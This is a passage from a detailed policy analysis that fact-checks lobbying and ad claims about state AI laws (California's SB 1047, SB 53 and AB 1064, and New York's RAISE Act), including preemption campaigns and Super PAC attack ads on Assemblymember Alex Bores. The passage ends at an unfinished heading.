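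The Alliance's strongest point is the ban on release, which was more explicit than anything in the EU rules. On that clause alone, one could reasonably call New York's bill the strictest. But "far more onerous than any" is misleading because it implies a much wider gap and leaves out the EU's many other requirements and much larger maximum fines.

### Could a company escape by leaving?

Y Combinator argued in its June 2024 letter that SB 1047 would create "a massive incentive" to move AI development out of California, because "Non-Californian companies will be free from this burden as written." Wiener called this simply inaccurate and replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were, "the same way that California's data privacy laws work."

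A month later, Andreessen Horowitz answered that the bill didn't "contain any nexus between its requirements and the state of California". The firm wrote that the bill didn't limit its requirements to developers that did business in the state or dealt with Californians in any way.

A16z was right about the wording. The bill lacked the clause that Wiener described. The July version defined a developer as any "person" who trained a covered model, and the final text that the California Legislature sent to the governor didn't add a condition about doing business in California. The state's main privacy law does have such a condition, defining a covered business partly as one that "does business in the State of California".

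But even without the missing clause, Y Combinator's claim is wrong, because the bill "as written" exempted nobody for being in Texas. To conclude that it did, a16z had to rely on a legal presumption from outside the bill, that a state's laws apply only within its borders. A court applying that presumption might have refused to enforce the bill's training rules against a lab that did all its training in Texas. It would have had much less reason to exempt the lab from the release rules once the lab offered its model to Californians, because the lab would be doing that part of its business in California.

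In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat. a16z cited the case for a different point, that most of the justices still think a state law can be unconstitutional if it burdens interstate commerce too heavily, and argued that SB 1047 did. That argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that developers could avoid the bill by moving, because the more the bill affected companies in other states, the less developers would have gained by leaving California.

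Wiener misdescribed the bill's text but was probably right about its main effect. Y Combinator's claim was false for any company that wanted customers in California, and a company that has spent $100 million on a model can hardly ignore a state with 39 million people. A lab that never released its model might have benefited from leaving, if a court agreed with a16z about training.

New York's legislature avoided this dispute by covering frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, as BillTrack50 summarises the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act. IRMI describes the same scope in the law that takes effect in 2027. The AI Alliance listed this rule on its campaign page but also warned there that companies might have to move their own research labs out of New York to avoid liability. Moving a lab to New Jersey would have made no difference if New Yorkers could still use the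 model. It could have helped a company that developed a model in New York only for internal use, since, as the Alliance pointed out, the act had no exception for research. That is a narrow basis for the AI Alliance's (2025) claim, in its June letter to legislative leaders, that the bill might cause a "flight of AI developers".

### Evidence about departures

To show that companies might leave, Andreessen Horowitz listed signs that California was already losing ground. The state came ninth for new technology businesses in 2023, and both San Francisco and San Jose lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. The firm named Apple, HP and Tesla as companies that had moved their headquarters or built major facilities in other states. (The source for HP is a headline about Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a separate company.)

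All of this happened before SB 1047 existed, so it can't show what an AI safety law does to an economy. It is some evidence that technology companies leave California when they find it hard to do business there, but they may also leave because of taxes, housing costs or wages. Wiener, by contrast, wrote that people predict an exodus whenever California regulates something and "It never works out that way". California's technology industry did grow under the state's privacy law, but nobody knows how much it would have grown without it.

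SB 53 offers a better test because it has been in force since 1 January 2026. So far, no published study seems to have measured its effect on jobs, and no frontier developer seems to have announced that it was leaving California because of it. A small effect would be hard to detect in an industry that is growing and changing so quickly. SB 53 is also considerably milder than SB 1047 or the RAISE Act as passed, so a quiet first year would not prove that the warnings about those bills were wrong. There can be no evidence from New York yet, and the forecasts about its June 2025 text can't be tested because that text never took effect.

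OpenAI's response to an Illinois bill is a little more informative. In 2026 Illinois legislators passed a frontier AI bill that follows the California and New York laws and adds mandatory outside audits from 2028. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* reports that OpenAI endorsed the bill after opposing similar ones. A company that was suffering badly under California's rules would be unlikely to support stricter ones in another state. However, large companies sometimes welcome regulation that they can afford and their smaller rivals can't, so the endorsement is weak evidence of how such rules affect other companies.

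### The ads for a national standard

The day after the AI Alliance's ads began, Build American AI, the non-profit arm of Leading the Future, started a much bigger campaign, announcing that it would spend $10 million urging Congress to adopt a national AI policy that overrides state laws. CNBC's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025) reported that the group would buy television, digital and social media ads and organise 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in the first week.

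Build American AI also ran ads to collect people's contact details. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* put the cost of these ads at $500,000 to $600,000 by early March 2026, for 10 to 12 million views. Viewers could sign up to help America "beat China" and "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home". The group then called the more than 500,000 people on its list "grassroots" supporters.

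Some of the ads opposed "state-by-state AI rules", which fairly summarized the group's position. Others were misleading, because many viewers would have taken them as calls for AI regulation, when the part of the plan that the group had made clear was the removal of state rules. One declared that "Congress must act now", and another asked people to support President Trump's call for "a national standard". Transformer found that neither Build American AI nor its affiliates had ever said concretely what the standard should require, and that the group's template letter to legislators asked them to "clear away unnecessary regulations".

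Some supporters of state AI laws also want a national standard. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, told CNBC on the day the campaign started that he strongly agreed there should "eventually" be a federal standard. He objected to blocking state laws before Congress had passed anything. A federal law could also be strict. In 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Neither California's law nor New York's requires such audits.

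Other groups joined in:

- Building America's Future, a pro-Trump group, paid at least $100,000 for an ad called "Now", which ran on national television and on digital platforms in Washington. It urged Congress to pass a single federal standard, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.
- The Innovation Council, led by Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, announced a $100 million campaign for Trump's AI agenda in the midterm elections. MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda* lists opposition to state AI safety laws as part of that agenda.

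Who funds these two groups is less clear than it is for Leading the Future, so they may not count as industry-funded campaigns.

In a Father's Day ad for preemption, a chatbot asks a woman whether she would also like to honour her "gestating parent", so as not to praise the patriarchy, and she screams. The Daily Wire's *See the Woke AI Father’s Day Scenario* quotes the voiceover: "Liberal lawmakers want to regulate AI in their states, and on their terms." The scene is a joke, but it implies that state AI laws would make chatbots talk like this. Nothing in SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which concern catastrophes and safety incidents, would do that.

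The 2026 preemption ads seem to have attacked state regulation in general. No ad campaign against the Illinois bill or the Obernolte-Trahan bill has attracted comparable attention.

### More than a thousand bills

Advocates of preemption often cite the number of state AI bills. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, spoke of "1,200" bills and of "Fifty states going in fifty different directions", according to *Patchwork or Consensus?*, Hayden's (2026) memo for the Institute for Family Studies. The number is accurate, but it is a count of bills introduced, on almost any subject connected with AI.

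Many such counts come from MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation for clients. In *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), MultiState says it defines "AI-related" broadly because its clients have different interests. Its total includes bills that create study committees, fund AI education, protect a "right to compute" or concern self-driving cars and facial recognition. Some of these bills help the industry. When New York legislators introduce the same bill in both houses, MultiState counts it twice. The state laws in Hayden's own study include budgets that fund the use of AI against invasive species.

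Most bills also die. By late November 2025, states had enacted 136 of the 1,136 bills that MultiState had counted so far that year. It sorted the 136 laws by what they required:

- 65 dealt with deepfakes, mostly by restricting what people may create or distribute.
- 19 applied only to government agencies' use of AI.
- 26 imposed no mandates at all.
- 26 put specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI.

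Even the laws in the last group are mostly narrow. One California law, for example, requires food delivery apps to let customers reach a human. Ten of the 26 laws mainly concerned developers. Six of those dealt with companion chatbots or AI that poses as a health professional, and only SB 53 was about frontier models.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions by different methods. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the bills themselves for *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”* and estimated that about 40 percent weren't really about AI, and that about 90 percent of the rest put no specific requirements on developers. He thought perhaps 40 bills a year mattered for frontier development, and that nearly all of those would fail. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and is unlikely to want more state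 regulation, put the number of substantive bills at a few dozen, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025).

| What is counted, for 2025 | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related bills introduced | 1,208 | MultiState |
| Bills that could affect private-sector AI, directly or indirectly | 210 | Future of Privacy Forum |
| AI-related laws enacted | 144 | MultiState |
| Laws with duties for private developers or users of AI | 28 | MultiState |
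| Frontier-model safety laws | 2 | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |

The MultiState figures in the table come from its year-end report, *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, and are slightly higher than its November figures. The count of 210 bills comes from Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), which left out hundreds of bills that mention AI only in passing. Of the 1,208 bills, 28 (2.3 percent) became laws with duties for private companies, so the 1,208 figure is a misleading measure of regulation.

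The complaint about a patchwork still has some basis, because companies have to track bills that might pass, and the number keeps growing. MultiState had counted 1,561 bills in 45 states by March 2026, according to Longterm Wiki. In January 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* conceded that the vast majority of the previous year's laws had been harmless. But it warned that legislators were now considering numerous substantive bills, and that there were several competing versions of "AI transparency" alone.

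The warning about a patchwork of state laws was accurate for chatbots. By July, states had enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots in 2026, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). Most build on the California and New York laws of 2025, but they differ, especially over whether companies must check users' ages. A small company with a companion chatbot could reasonably object to having to read them all.

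The patchwork complaint is much weaker for frontier models. Brennen found only two states with frontier safety laws in force or due to take effect, with Illinois about to become the third. Connecticut had copied only the whistleblower protections. California's and New York's laws are very similar. The obvious difference is the deadline for reporting incidents, but a developer can satisfy both laws by reporting everything within 72 hours, and within 24 hours in an emergency. Adler asked critics of the patchwork to identify laws that conflict, which would be better evidence than the number of bills.

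Hayden overstates the opposite case. He usefully finds that only 33 of 276 AI-related laws from 2023 to 2025 regulated developers or users of AI, in just 12 states. But he also concludes from the laws' shared themes that Americans have reached a "growing consensus" on AI policy. Two states that are both concerned about children's safety can still require different things of the same chatbot.

After Hochul signed the RAISE Act, American Innovators Network, which had warned of hundreds of thousands of lost jobs, switched to the patchwork argument. In *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, its executive director, Vanessa Day, welcomed the governor's amendments but regretted that the law added to a "growing patchwork" for "small developers to navigate". The law places no obligations on most small developers, because they will never train a frontier model.

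### Losing to China

The argument about China is older than the preemption campaign. Between February and June 2024, the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, spent $150,000 to $190,000 on Facebook ads against AI regulation, several times what the AI Alliance later spent on its ads about jobs. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* found two recurring arguments in more than 150 of the American Edge Project's ads: that regulation would hurt small businesses and that China would overtake the United States.

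When Leading the Future announced that it would oppose Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, it promised to fight policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to Newsio's *Here’s what’s in the RAISE Act* (2025). This forecast assumes that a state law would slow American developers, that the delay would be long enough to matter, and that Chinese developers would avoid a similar delay.

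In June 2026, after leaving the White House, Sacks warned that overregulation could make the United States lose a lead of six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). A law that delayed every new model by three months would use up between a third and a half of that lead.

SB 53 has no waiting period and requires no permission to train or release a model. Its main burden is paperwork, much of it about testing that the largest developers had already promised to do. The American Innovators Network complained that the RAISE Act "duplicates existing safeguards", but claimed on the same page that the act would stop AI innovation. These claims are hard to reconcile, because companies that already had the safeguards would have lost only the time it took to document them.

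The June version of the RAISE Act could have caused a real delay, because it banned the release of any model with an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people. To object to that delay, opponents would have had to argue that beating China justified releasing such a model, or that regulators would wrongly apply the ban to safe models. The second argument has merit, because nobody knew how courts would interpret "unreasonable", but the ads didn't make it.

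Chinese developers would have had some advantage, because New York can't regulate a model that a company trains and sells only in China, but they would have had none in New York, where the act applied to any large developer's model, wherever the company came from. An American lab competing for customers in Asia or Europe could also have released its model there while it sorted out a problem with New York's rules.

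Little evidence supports the warning that SB 53 or the RAISE Act would slow American AI companies enough to help Chinese ones. None of the campaigns seems to have published an estimate of how many days either law would delay a developer. Nobody can rule out, however, that a large number of strict state laws would eventually have that effect.

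## The claim that a child-safety bill would take AI out of classrooms

Ads against AB 1064, California's 2025 bill on companion chatbots for under-18s, warned that schools would lose AI tools. This claim is harder to judge than the forecasts about jobs and China. The version of the bill that passed did not mention schools, but its wording supported the warning more than the bill's backers admitted.

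### The ads and the campaign page

For *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, Lima-Strong (2025) counted the American Innovators Network's ads in Meta's ad library, a public archive of political ads. In the three months to late September 2025, the network spent more than $50,000 on over 90 ads about California politics. More than two dozen attacked AB 1064, which the network said would "hurt classrooms" and block "the tools students and teachers need". Dozens more attacked another bill by its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. If every ad cost about the same, the network spent around $14,000 on ads against AB 1064.

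TechNet spent roughly $10,000 on more than a dozen ads against AB 1064. It warned that the bill would "slam the brakes" on innovation and that "our teachers won't be equipped to prepare students for the future."

These sums were small compared with what groups spent on lobbying. TechNet and Chamber of Progress each reported spending nearly $200,000 to lobby the California legislature on this and many other bills in the first half of 2025. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored AB 1064, reported spending more than $94,000.

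The network also wrote on a campaign page, *Don't Let AB 1064 Stifle Innovation in Tech*, that the bill "could jeopardize access to tools like ChatGPT, Claude, or Grok" and would create "costly hurdles" for startups that build tools for classrooms and libraries.

### What the bill said

AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025) reproduces the text that passed. It defined a companion chatbot as a generative AI system that "simulates a sustained humanlike relationship" by combining three behaviours:

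- keeping information about earlier interactions and the user's preferences, to personalise the conversation and encourage more of it
- asking emotion-based questions that the user hasn't prompted
- sustaining an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user

The bill exempted chatbots that a business used solely for customer service or internal purposes, and systems "solely designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. It had no exemption for education.

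Nobody could offer a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of any of these:

- encouraging self-harm, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- offering therapy without a professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- engaging in sexually explicit exchanges
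- putting validation of the user's beliefs or desires ahead of "factual accuracy or the child's safety"
- pursuing engagement at the expense of the other safeguards

The attorney general could seek $25,000 for each violation, and a child who suffered actual harm could sue. Until 2027, a company was responsible only for users it actually knew to be children. This limit would have helped a general service with anonymous users, but not a company selling to schools, because such a company knows who its users are. The duties also applied to local government agencies, so a public school district that gave its students a companion chatbot might have been liable itself.

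Earlier versions were quite different, as the summaries on CalMatters' *AB 1064* page show:

| Version (2025) | Chatbots covered | Other AI covered |
|---|---|---|
| Before 23 May | Any that children were meant to use or very likely to use | The same |
| 23 May and 17 July | Those that would foreseeably meet a user's "social needs" and could foreseeably attempt therapy, cause a harmful attachment or manipulate a child into harmful behaviour | AI that assessed a child's emotions, gave a child a social score, or used a child's biometric data for most purposes |
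| 29 August | As in July, but only those with a persona offering companionship or therapy | Much the same as in July |
| 5 September, as passed | Those that did all three things in the definition above | None |

The July text of AB 1064, the California Legislature's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), would have barred companies from making AI systems for children that assessed a child's emotional state, except in medical care. The American Innovators Network's page praised "adaptive chatbots that can detect frustration" and adjust lessons to suit, which this rule would have banned. Some of the network's ads probably ran while the rule was still in the bill, and those ads could truthfully have said that AB 1064 would ban some classroom tools.

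Staff of the Senate Rules Committee wrote that the September amendments "significantly narrow the scope of the bill". That was right overall, because the amendments removed the rules on emotions and biometric data. But they also removed the condition, listed in the committee's analysis of the August version, that a chatbot must have a companionship or therapy persona to be covered. The bill therefore potentially covered general-purpose chatbots without such a persona again, a week after the late-August version had excluded them.

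Some opponents described a much older version of the bill. On 27 August, Adam Kovacevich, the head of Chamber of Progress, wrote in the Times of San Diego (2025) that AB 1064 banned "covered AI systems", a category including "any AI that might possibly be used by minors". His description resembles the version that the legislature had replaced in May, so it was false by the time he published it. Lima-Strong reports that the article circulated in the legislature before the final votes. Kovacevich had a better point about medical devices, because the July limits on biometric data had no exception for medical care.

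### The argument behind the ads

The ads didn't explain how a bill about companion chatbots would affect schools. The trade associations' letters did, and their argument goes like this:

1. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT meet the definition of a companion chatbot.
2. No developer can make such a chatbot "not foreseeably capable" of the listed harms.
3. Developers will therefore bar minors.
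4. Classrooms will therefore lose the tools that students and teachers need.

### Do general-purpose chatbots meet the definition?

Supporters of the bill conceded much of this. In the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), Assembly staff wrote that the definition "embraces general-purpose chatbots that simulate sustained humanlike relationships". They cited the version of ChatGPT that, according to a lawsuit, had coached 16-year-old Adam Raine before his suicide. Common Sense Media's fact sheet, *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids*, notes that companion features "regularly appear" in chatbots not intended as companions.

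The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, went further. In a veto request to Governor Gavin Newsom on 19 September, CCIA (2025) argued that the definition might cover "effectively all chatbots". It pointed out that most chatbots keep some context and will discuss personal matters if the user raises them, which is plausible. Its argument about emotion-based questions, a phrase the bill left undefined, was weaker. The association argued that a chatbot that asks whether the user needs anything is asking about a desire, and that a desire is an emotion. That reading would turn even routine offers of service into emotion-based questions. The association's better example was a chatbot that prompts a child to write about their feelings in a journal.

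A chatbot had to do all three things to meet the definition, so a company could have avoided the bill by switching one of them off for users under 18. CCIA acknowledged that a chatbot "explicitly configured to retain no context" might not qualify. A chatbot without a memory could still explain photosynthesis to a student. Stopping a chatbot from asking emotional questions would be less reliable, because language models don't follow instructions perfectly and the bill didn't specify how many such questions were too many.

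So the bill probably did cover some general-purpose chatbots as companies offered them in 2025, but companies could have changed them.

### Could any developer meet the standard?

The opponents' case was strongest here. The test was what a chatbot could foreseeably do, regardless of how often it did it or how careful its developer had been. Language models give varied answers to the same question, and CCIA noted that some users will predictably try to get around a chatbot's restrictions. Developers would also find it hard to call a failure in a long conversation unforeseeable, because the legislature declared in the bill's findings that safety measures are "less effective in longer, multiturn conversations".

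Supporters described a milder rule. According to Common Sense Media's fact sheet, companies could offer companion chatbots to minors if the chatbots had "guardrails to protect against harm". Bauer-Kahan told Lima-Strong that the bill required chatbots that "do not do the most harmful things". But a chatbot can have guardrails and never harm anyone, yet still be foreseeably capable of causing harm. The fact sheet was therefore misleading on the point that worried developers most.

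A court might have read "foreseeably" more generously and excused failures that thorough testing had not revealed, but a developer could only have found out through a lawsuit.

The bill would not have required chatbots to give factually accurate answers, although critics complained that it would, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). A chatbot that gets a date wrong has made a mistake, but it hasn't put the user's beliefs ahead of the truth, which is what the standard addressed. The industry coalition had a better example in a seven-year-old who asks ChatGPT whether Santa is real. Playing along does favour the child's belief over accuracy, and the clause made no exception for such cases, although the attorney general would have been very unlikely to sue over one.

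Bauer-Kahan and two colleagues later chose a more forgiving standard in their 2026 bill, SB 1119, which the legislature passed and sent to the governor. The bill makes companies liable for failing to take "reasonable measures" to prevent harmful outputs (California State Senate, *A Victory for Children*). A careful developer can meet that standard even if its chatbot sometimes produces such outputs.

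### Would developers bar minors?

Some companies would have barred minors from their chatbots under AB 1064, and the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, wanted something close to that for companion apps. In June 2025 it announced that the bill "would ban AI companions for minors" (Common Sense Media, 2025), but by September it wrote that the bill would "strictly limit" them. Character.AI, whose users chat with role-play characters, barred minors from its chatbots even though AB 1064 never became law, according to Bay City News' *Bay Area Legislators Introduce Bill to Protect Children From AI Companion Chatbots* (2026).

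Character.AI is a poor guide to what other companies would do, though, because its main product is simulated relationships. OpenAI could have removed companion features from teenagers' accounts and kept them as users. A company that sells only to schools couldn't bar minors without losing its customers, so it would have had a strong reason to redesign its product instead. Still, a large developer might have decided that young users weren't worth the risk of lawsuits, and Newsom cited the possibility of an unintended ban when he vetoed the bill.

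Opponents often called the bill a ban without explaining how it would lead to one. The American Innovators Network titled a statement on the bill's passage "AB 1064 AI Chatbot Ban", without the words "companion" or "minors". CCIA wrote in *California Wraps Up Legislative Session With AI, Chatbot Measures Under Consideration* (2025) that the bill would in effect prohibit "any chatbot that could potentially be accessed by children". This was false, because the bill's text from four days earlier exempted customer-service chatbots. CCIA thanked legislators for that exemption in its letter to Newsom.

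### Would classrooms lose their tools?

If ChatGPT had barred minors, students would have lost something useful. Common Sense Media's own figures show that 7 in 10 teenagers have used general AI applications. CCIA was also right that teachers would find it harder to show students how to use AI if the students couldn't use it.

But the bill put no limits on adults, so teachers could have kept using any chatbot to plan lessons or write quizzes. Much classroom software also falls outside the definition. The industry coalition told legislators that students would lose translation tools, but the definition doesn't cover those because they don't ask users about their feelings. The ads presented a possible loss of general-purpose chatbots as the loss of classroom AI in general.

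An exemption for schools in the 2025 bill would have answered most of this objection, though it might also have let companion features into classrooms. As of July 2026, SB 1119 also lacked an exemption for schools, although it exempted colleges that offered a chatbot only in educational settings, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026).

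### A homework tutor and a role-play companion

Suppose one company sells an algebra tutor that remembers which problems a student got wrong, and another sells an app in which teenagers chat with a fictional boyfriend or girlfriend.

| Under the September text | Algebra tutor | Role-play companion |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps information to personalise the conversation | Yes | Yes |
| Asks unprompted emotion-based questions | No | Yes |
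| Sustains a dialogue about personal matters | No | Yes |
| Companion chatbot? | No | Yes |
| What the company must do about minors | Nothing | Meet the "not foreseeably capable" standard or keep them out |

The companion app would probably have had to keep minors out, as the bill intended. The tutor could have carried on as before.

The tutor may meet the whole definition if its developer makes it friendlier, so that it asks a struggling student whether something is wrong at home, remembers the answer and follows up the next day. A chatbot for practising Spanish is harder to classify, because "What makes you happy?" is an ordinary exercise for a beginner. If the chatbot remembers the answers and builds later lessons around them, its developer would want legal advice on whether the definition covers it.

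Bauer-Kahan told Axios that the bill "would have still allowed for educational tools for children". It would have allowed the algebra tutor, but it is less certain that it would have allowed the Spanish one. Her office wrote on the California State Assembly's *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots* page that the bill was "not going after these learning benefits". That is a fair description of her aim, but a court would have applied the bill's definition.

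### "Could jeopardize access" and "block the tools"

The claim that AB 1064 "could jeopardize access to tools like ChatGPT, Claude, or Grok" was a reasonable forecast because the definition could cover those chatbots, the standard was very hard to meet, and barring minors was one plausible response. The sentence omits that only minors' access was at risk, but the page's opening line explains that the bill was about minors. The concern about access was not false, although Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that supported the bill, wrote in *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge* that the network had used targeted ads "to spread false concerns".

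The claim that the bill would block "the tools students and teachers need" was misleading because it presented a possible side effect as certain and implied that teachers would lose tools the bill didn't affect. The claim was easier to defend before 5 September, when the bill still banned tutors that assessed a child's emotions, but even then most classroom software was unaffected. Lima-Strong quotes only fragments of the ads, and the claim would be less misleading if the full wording said the bill "could" block these tools. Aodhan Downey, a lobbyist for the industry group CCIA, was more careful when he testified to legislators in July. He said the bill "could unintentionally block" young people from useful AI tools, including personalised tutoring, according to GovTech's *Child-Safety Chatbot Bill Clears Senate*.

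TechNet's prediction that teachers "won't be equipped" has much less support. It would come true only if students lost access to general-purpose chatbots and teachers then had no other way to teach them about AI.

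## Attack ads on a bill's sponsor

Unlike the ads against AB 1064, which were about the bill itself, the largest ad campaign connected with New York's RAISE Act attacked the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores. After the first ad, the campaign was mostly about a job he had left in 2019.

Bores was running in the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, which covers upper and midtown Manhattan and is one of the most Democratic seats in the country. Nearly a dozen candidates wanted to succeed the retiring Representative Jerry Nadler. In November 2025 the super PAC network Leading the Future picked Bores as its first target. The network openly gave his sponsorship of the RAISE Act as the reason, according to Common Dreams.

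### Why the ads changed the subject

Polls suggest why an AI super PAC might prefer to talk about other issues. Wright, in *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*, cites a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if the rules slowed AI development. AI also ranked 29th out of 39 issues by importance to voters, according to research cited by Rogelberg (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

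Immigration enforcement was a much better subject for an attack ad, because tying a Manhattan Democrat to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could seriously damage his campaign. By late January 2026 federal agents had killed two people in Minneapolis, and Bores and most of his rivals wanted to abolish ICE.

Such an ad could also punish Bores for the RAISE Act without mentioning it. It only had to make voters dislike him, and other legislators already knew from the November announcement why the network was spending the money. Adam Kovacevich, whose trade association had lobbied against SB 1047, told Rogelberg that these campaigns are partly about "sending a signal to other politicians."

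### The December ad about the RAISE Act

Think Big, the network's arm for Democratic races, ran its first ad against Bores in December 2025 and spent nearly $120,000 on it. In the ad, Think Big warned that the RAISE Act would "fail to keep people safe" and "crush jobs," according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. The ad started the same week Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with language very close to California's SB 53. Hochul hadn't signed any version yet, so the ad's claims are best compared with the bill both houses had passed in June.

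The claim that the bill would "fail to keep people safe" is a prediction. It is reasonable to doubt that the bill would prevent a catastrophe, since it left companies to write their own safety protocols. But the June text also banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul's draft dropped that ban, and AI companies had been urging her to follow SB 53, which never had one.

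*A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Leading the Future later accepted the amended act. The network had attacked the bill for failing to keep people safe, then accepted it after it had lost its strongest safety rule. Most viewers would have guessed that whoever paid for the ad wanted more protection. Nobody can disprove the ad's prediction, but the ad was misleading about what the two sides disagreed on.

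The "crush jobs" claim has the same problem as the AI Alliance's ads about job growth, but to a greater degree. The bill put duties on only a handful of companies, and nobody seems to have published an estimate suggesting that these duties would eliminate many jobs.

Some of Bores's allies also misdescribed the bill. When Leading the Future announced its target, The Tech Oversight Project (2025) said that the RAISE Act would protect people from AI's "most deadly harms, including dangerous AI chatbots", which it said were already killing young people. The bill dealt only with large-scale disasters, as the group itself explained later in its press release. Other bills, such as AB 1064, addressed chatbots that harm individual teenagers.

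### The Palantir ads

In late January 2026 Think Big turned to Bores's years at Palantir, a data company that has long worked for US defence, intelligence and immigration agencies. The group's new ad, quoted in City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12*, claimed he made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE" and accused him of "enabling ICE" and "powering their deportations". Think Big had already spent $326,000 showing it on television and online.

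Wright describes a Think Big ad from about the same time that showed Bores's LinkedIn page. The narrator said, "He's running from his past, while ICE is in our communities," and then, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech."

By 12 February the network had spent $1 million on the Palantir attack, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). That is about eight times what it had spent on the ad about the RAISE Act.

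### Did Bores build technology for ICE?

The charge combines several statements, some much better supported than others:

1. Bores worked at Palantir until 2019.
2. Palantir had a contract with ICE during those years.
3. Bores built or sold the technology that ICE used.
4. Palantir paid him for that work.

The present tense in "ICE is powered by Bores' tech" adds another statement, that ICE still uses whatever he built.

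Nobody disputes that Bores worked at Palantir. According to City & State's *Alex Bores' work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance*, he joined as a data scientist in November 2014 and left in March 2019, by which time he was one of a few people leading its federal government work.

The contract is also well established. Morris (2017) reported that Palantir was developing a system called Investigative Case Management for ICE under a $41 million contract awarded in 2014. The ad's reference to deportations has some support too. In 2017, about two years before Bores left Palantir, The Intercept reported that ICE's deportation division also had access to the system. Palantir said early in Trump's first term that it worked with the ICE division that investigates trafficking and terrorism, not the one that deports people.

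The claim that Bores built or sold this technology is the weak point. His seniority is the best evidence for it, because someone who helped lead Palantir's federal business might well have been involved with a federal client as important as ICE. Bores says he never worked on the ICE contract and that his projects were for other agencies, including the Departments of Justice and Veterans Affairs. His campaign says he declined when the government asked to include immigration work in a Justice Department contract. City & State reported that his time at Palantir overlapped with the ICE contract, but cited no document or witness linking him to the work.

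This defence comes almost entirely from Bores and his staff, who stood to benefit from it. A former manager's account or a record of who worked on which contract would strengthen it.

A patent that names Bores doesn't settle the matter. City & State describes it as a 2018 patent for a database system. His campaign said Palantir used the software to read large banks' loan records for the Justice Department, not for ICE. Patent Leaderboard's *Alexander Bores* lists two Palantir patents, granted in 2021 and 2023, both for a "multi-database document search system architecture". Each names Bores and 16 other inventors. The 2018 date may be the year of the application.

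The patents show only that Bores helped design general-purpose software at Palantir for searching several databases at once. An immigration agency might want such software, but so might a bank regulator or a hospital, and a patent doesn't record which customers used the invention.

Fast Company's *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores* reports that two current and three former Palantir employees called the campaign opportunistic. Some thought it misrepresented Bores's record, while others said Palantir's approach to its ICE work had changed since he left. These opinions are some evidence that the ads were unfair, but the employees may not know every project Bores worked on.

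Josh Vlasto, who helps run both Leading the Future and Think Big, responded to Bores's complaints by demanding that he disclose which products he had worked on and whether Palantir had used them for ICE. But the ad had already told viewers that Bores built technology for ICE. Vlasto's demand is the most telling evidence about that claim, because it suggests that Think Big had no proof.

Bores almost certainly earned "hundreds of thousands of dollars" at Palantir, since a salary of only $50,000 a year would have come to more than $200,000 over his time there. But the ad said he earned it from building and selling technology for ICE, which nobody has shown. A more generous reading is that some of Palantir's revenue came from ICE and the company paid its staff out of its revenue, but that would be equally true of every Palantir employee, whatever their job.

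The claim that his technology "powers" ICE today is even harder to defend. Fortune (2025) reported that ICE had given Palantir a new $30 million contract that year for a system to track people who choose to leave the country and to help the agency decide whom to target. Bores had left the company about six years earlier. Some of his work may still be in use, since old code can survive in new systems, but the ad presented this possibility as fact.

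The ads were therefore accurate about Bores's employer and the contract, but had no published evidence for their main accusation. That accusation is better described as unsupported than false, because the main evidence against it is Bores's own account. The ads as a whole were misleading because they presented a guess about his work as part of his record.

A fair ad on the same subject could have said that Bores helped lead Palantir's federal business while ICE was a client and stayed for about two years after the contract became controversial. The civil rights group Arc of Justice made roughly this criticism in January, objecting to politicians whose careers were "deeply embedded in the very machinery" that sustains ICE. Such an ad might have hurt Bores in Manhattan almost as much as the real ads did.

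### The reason Bores gave for leaving

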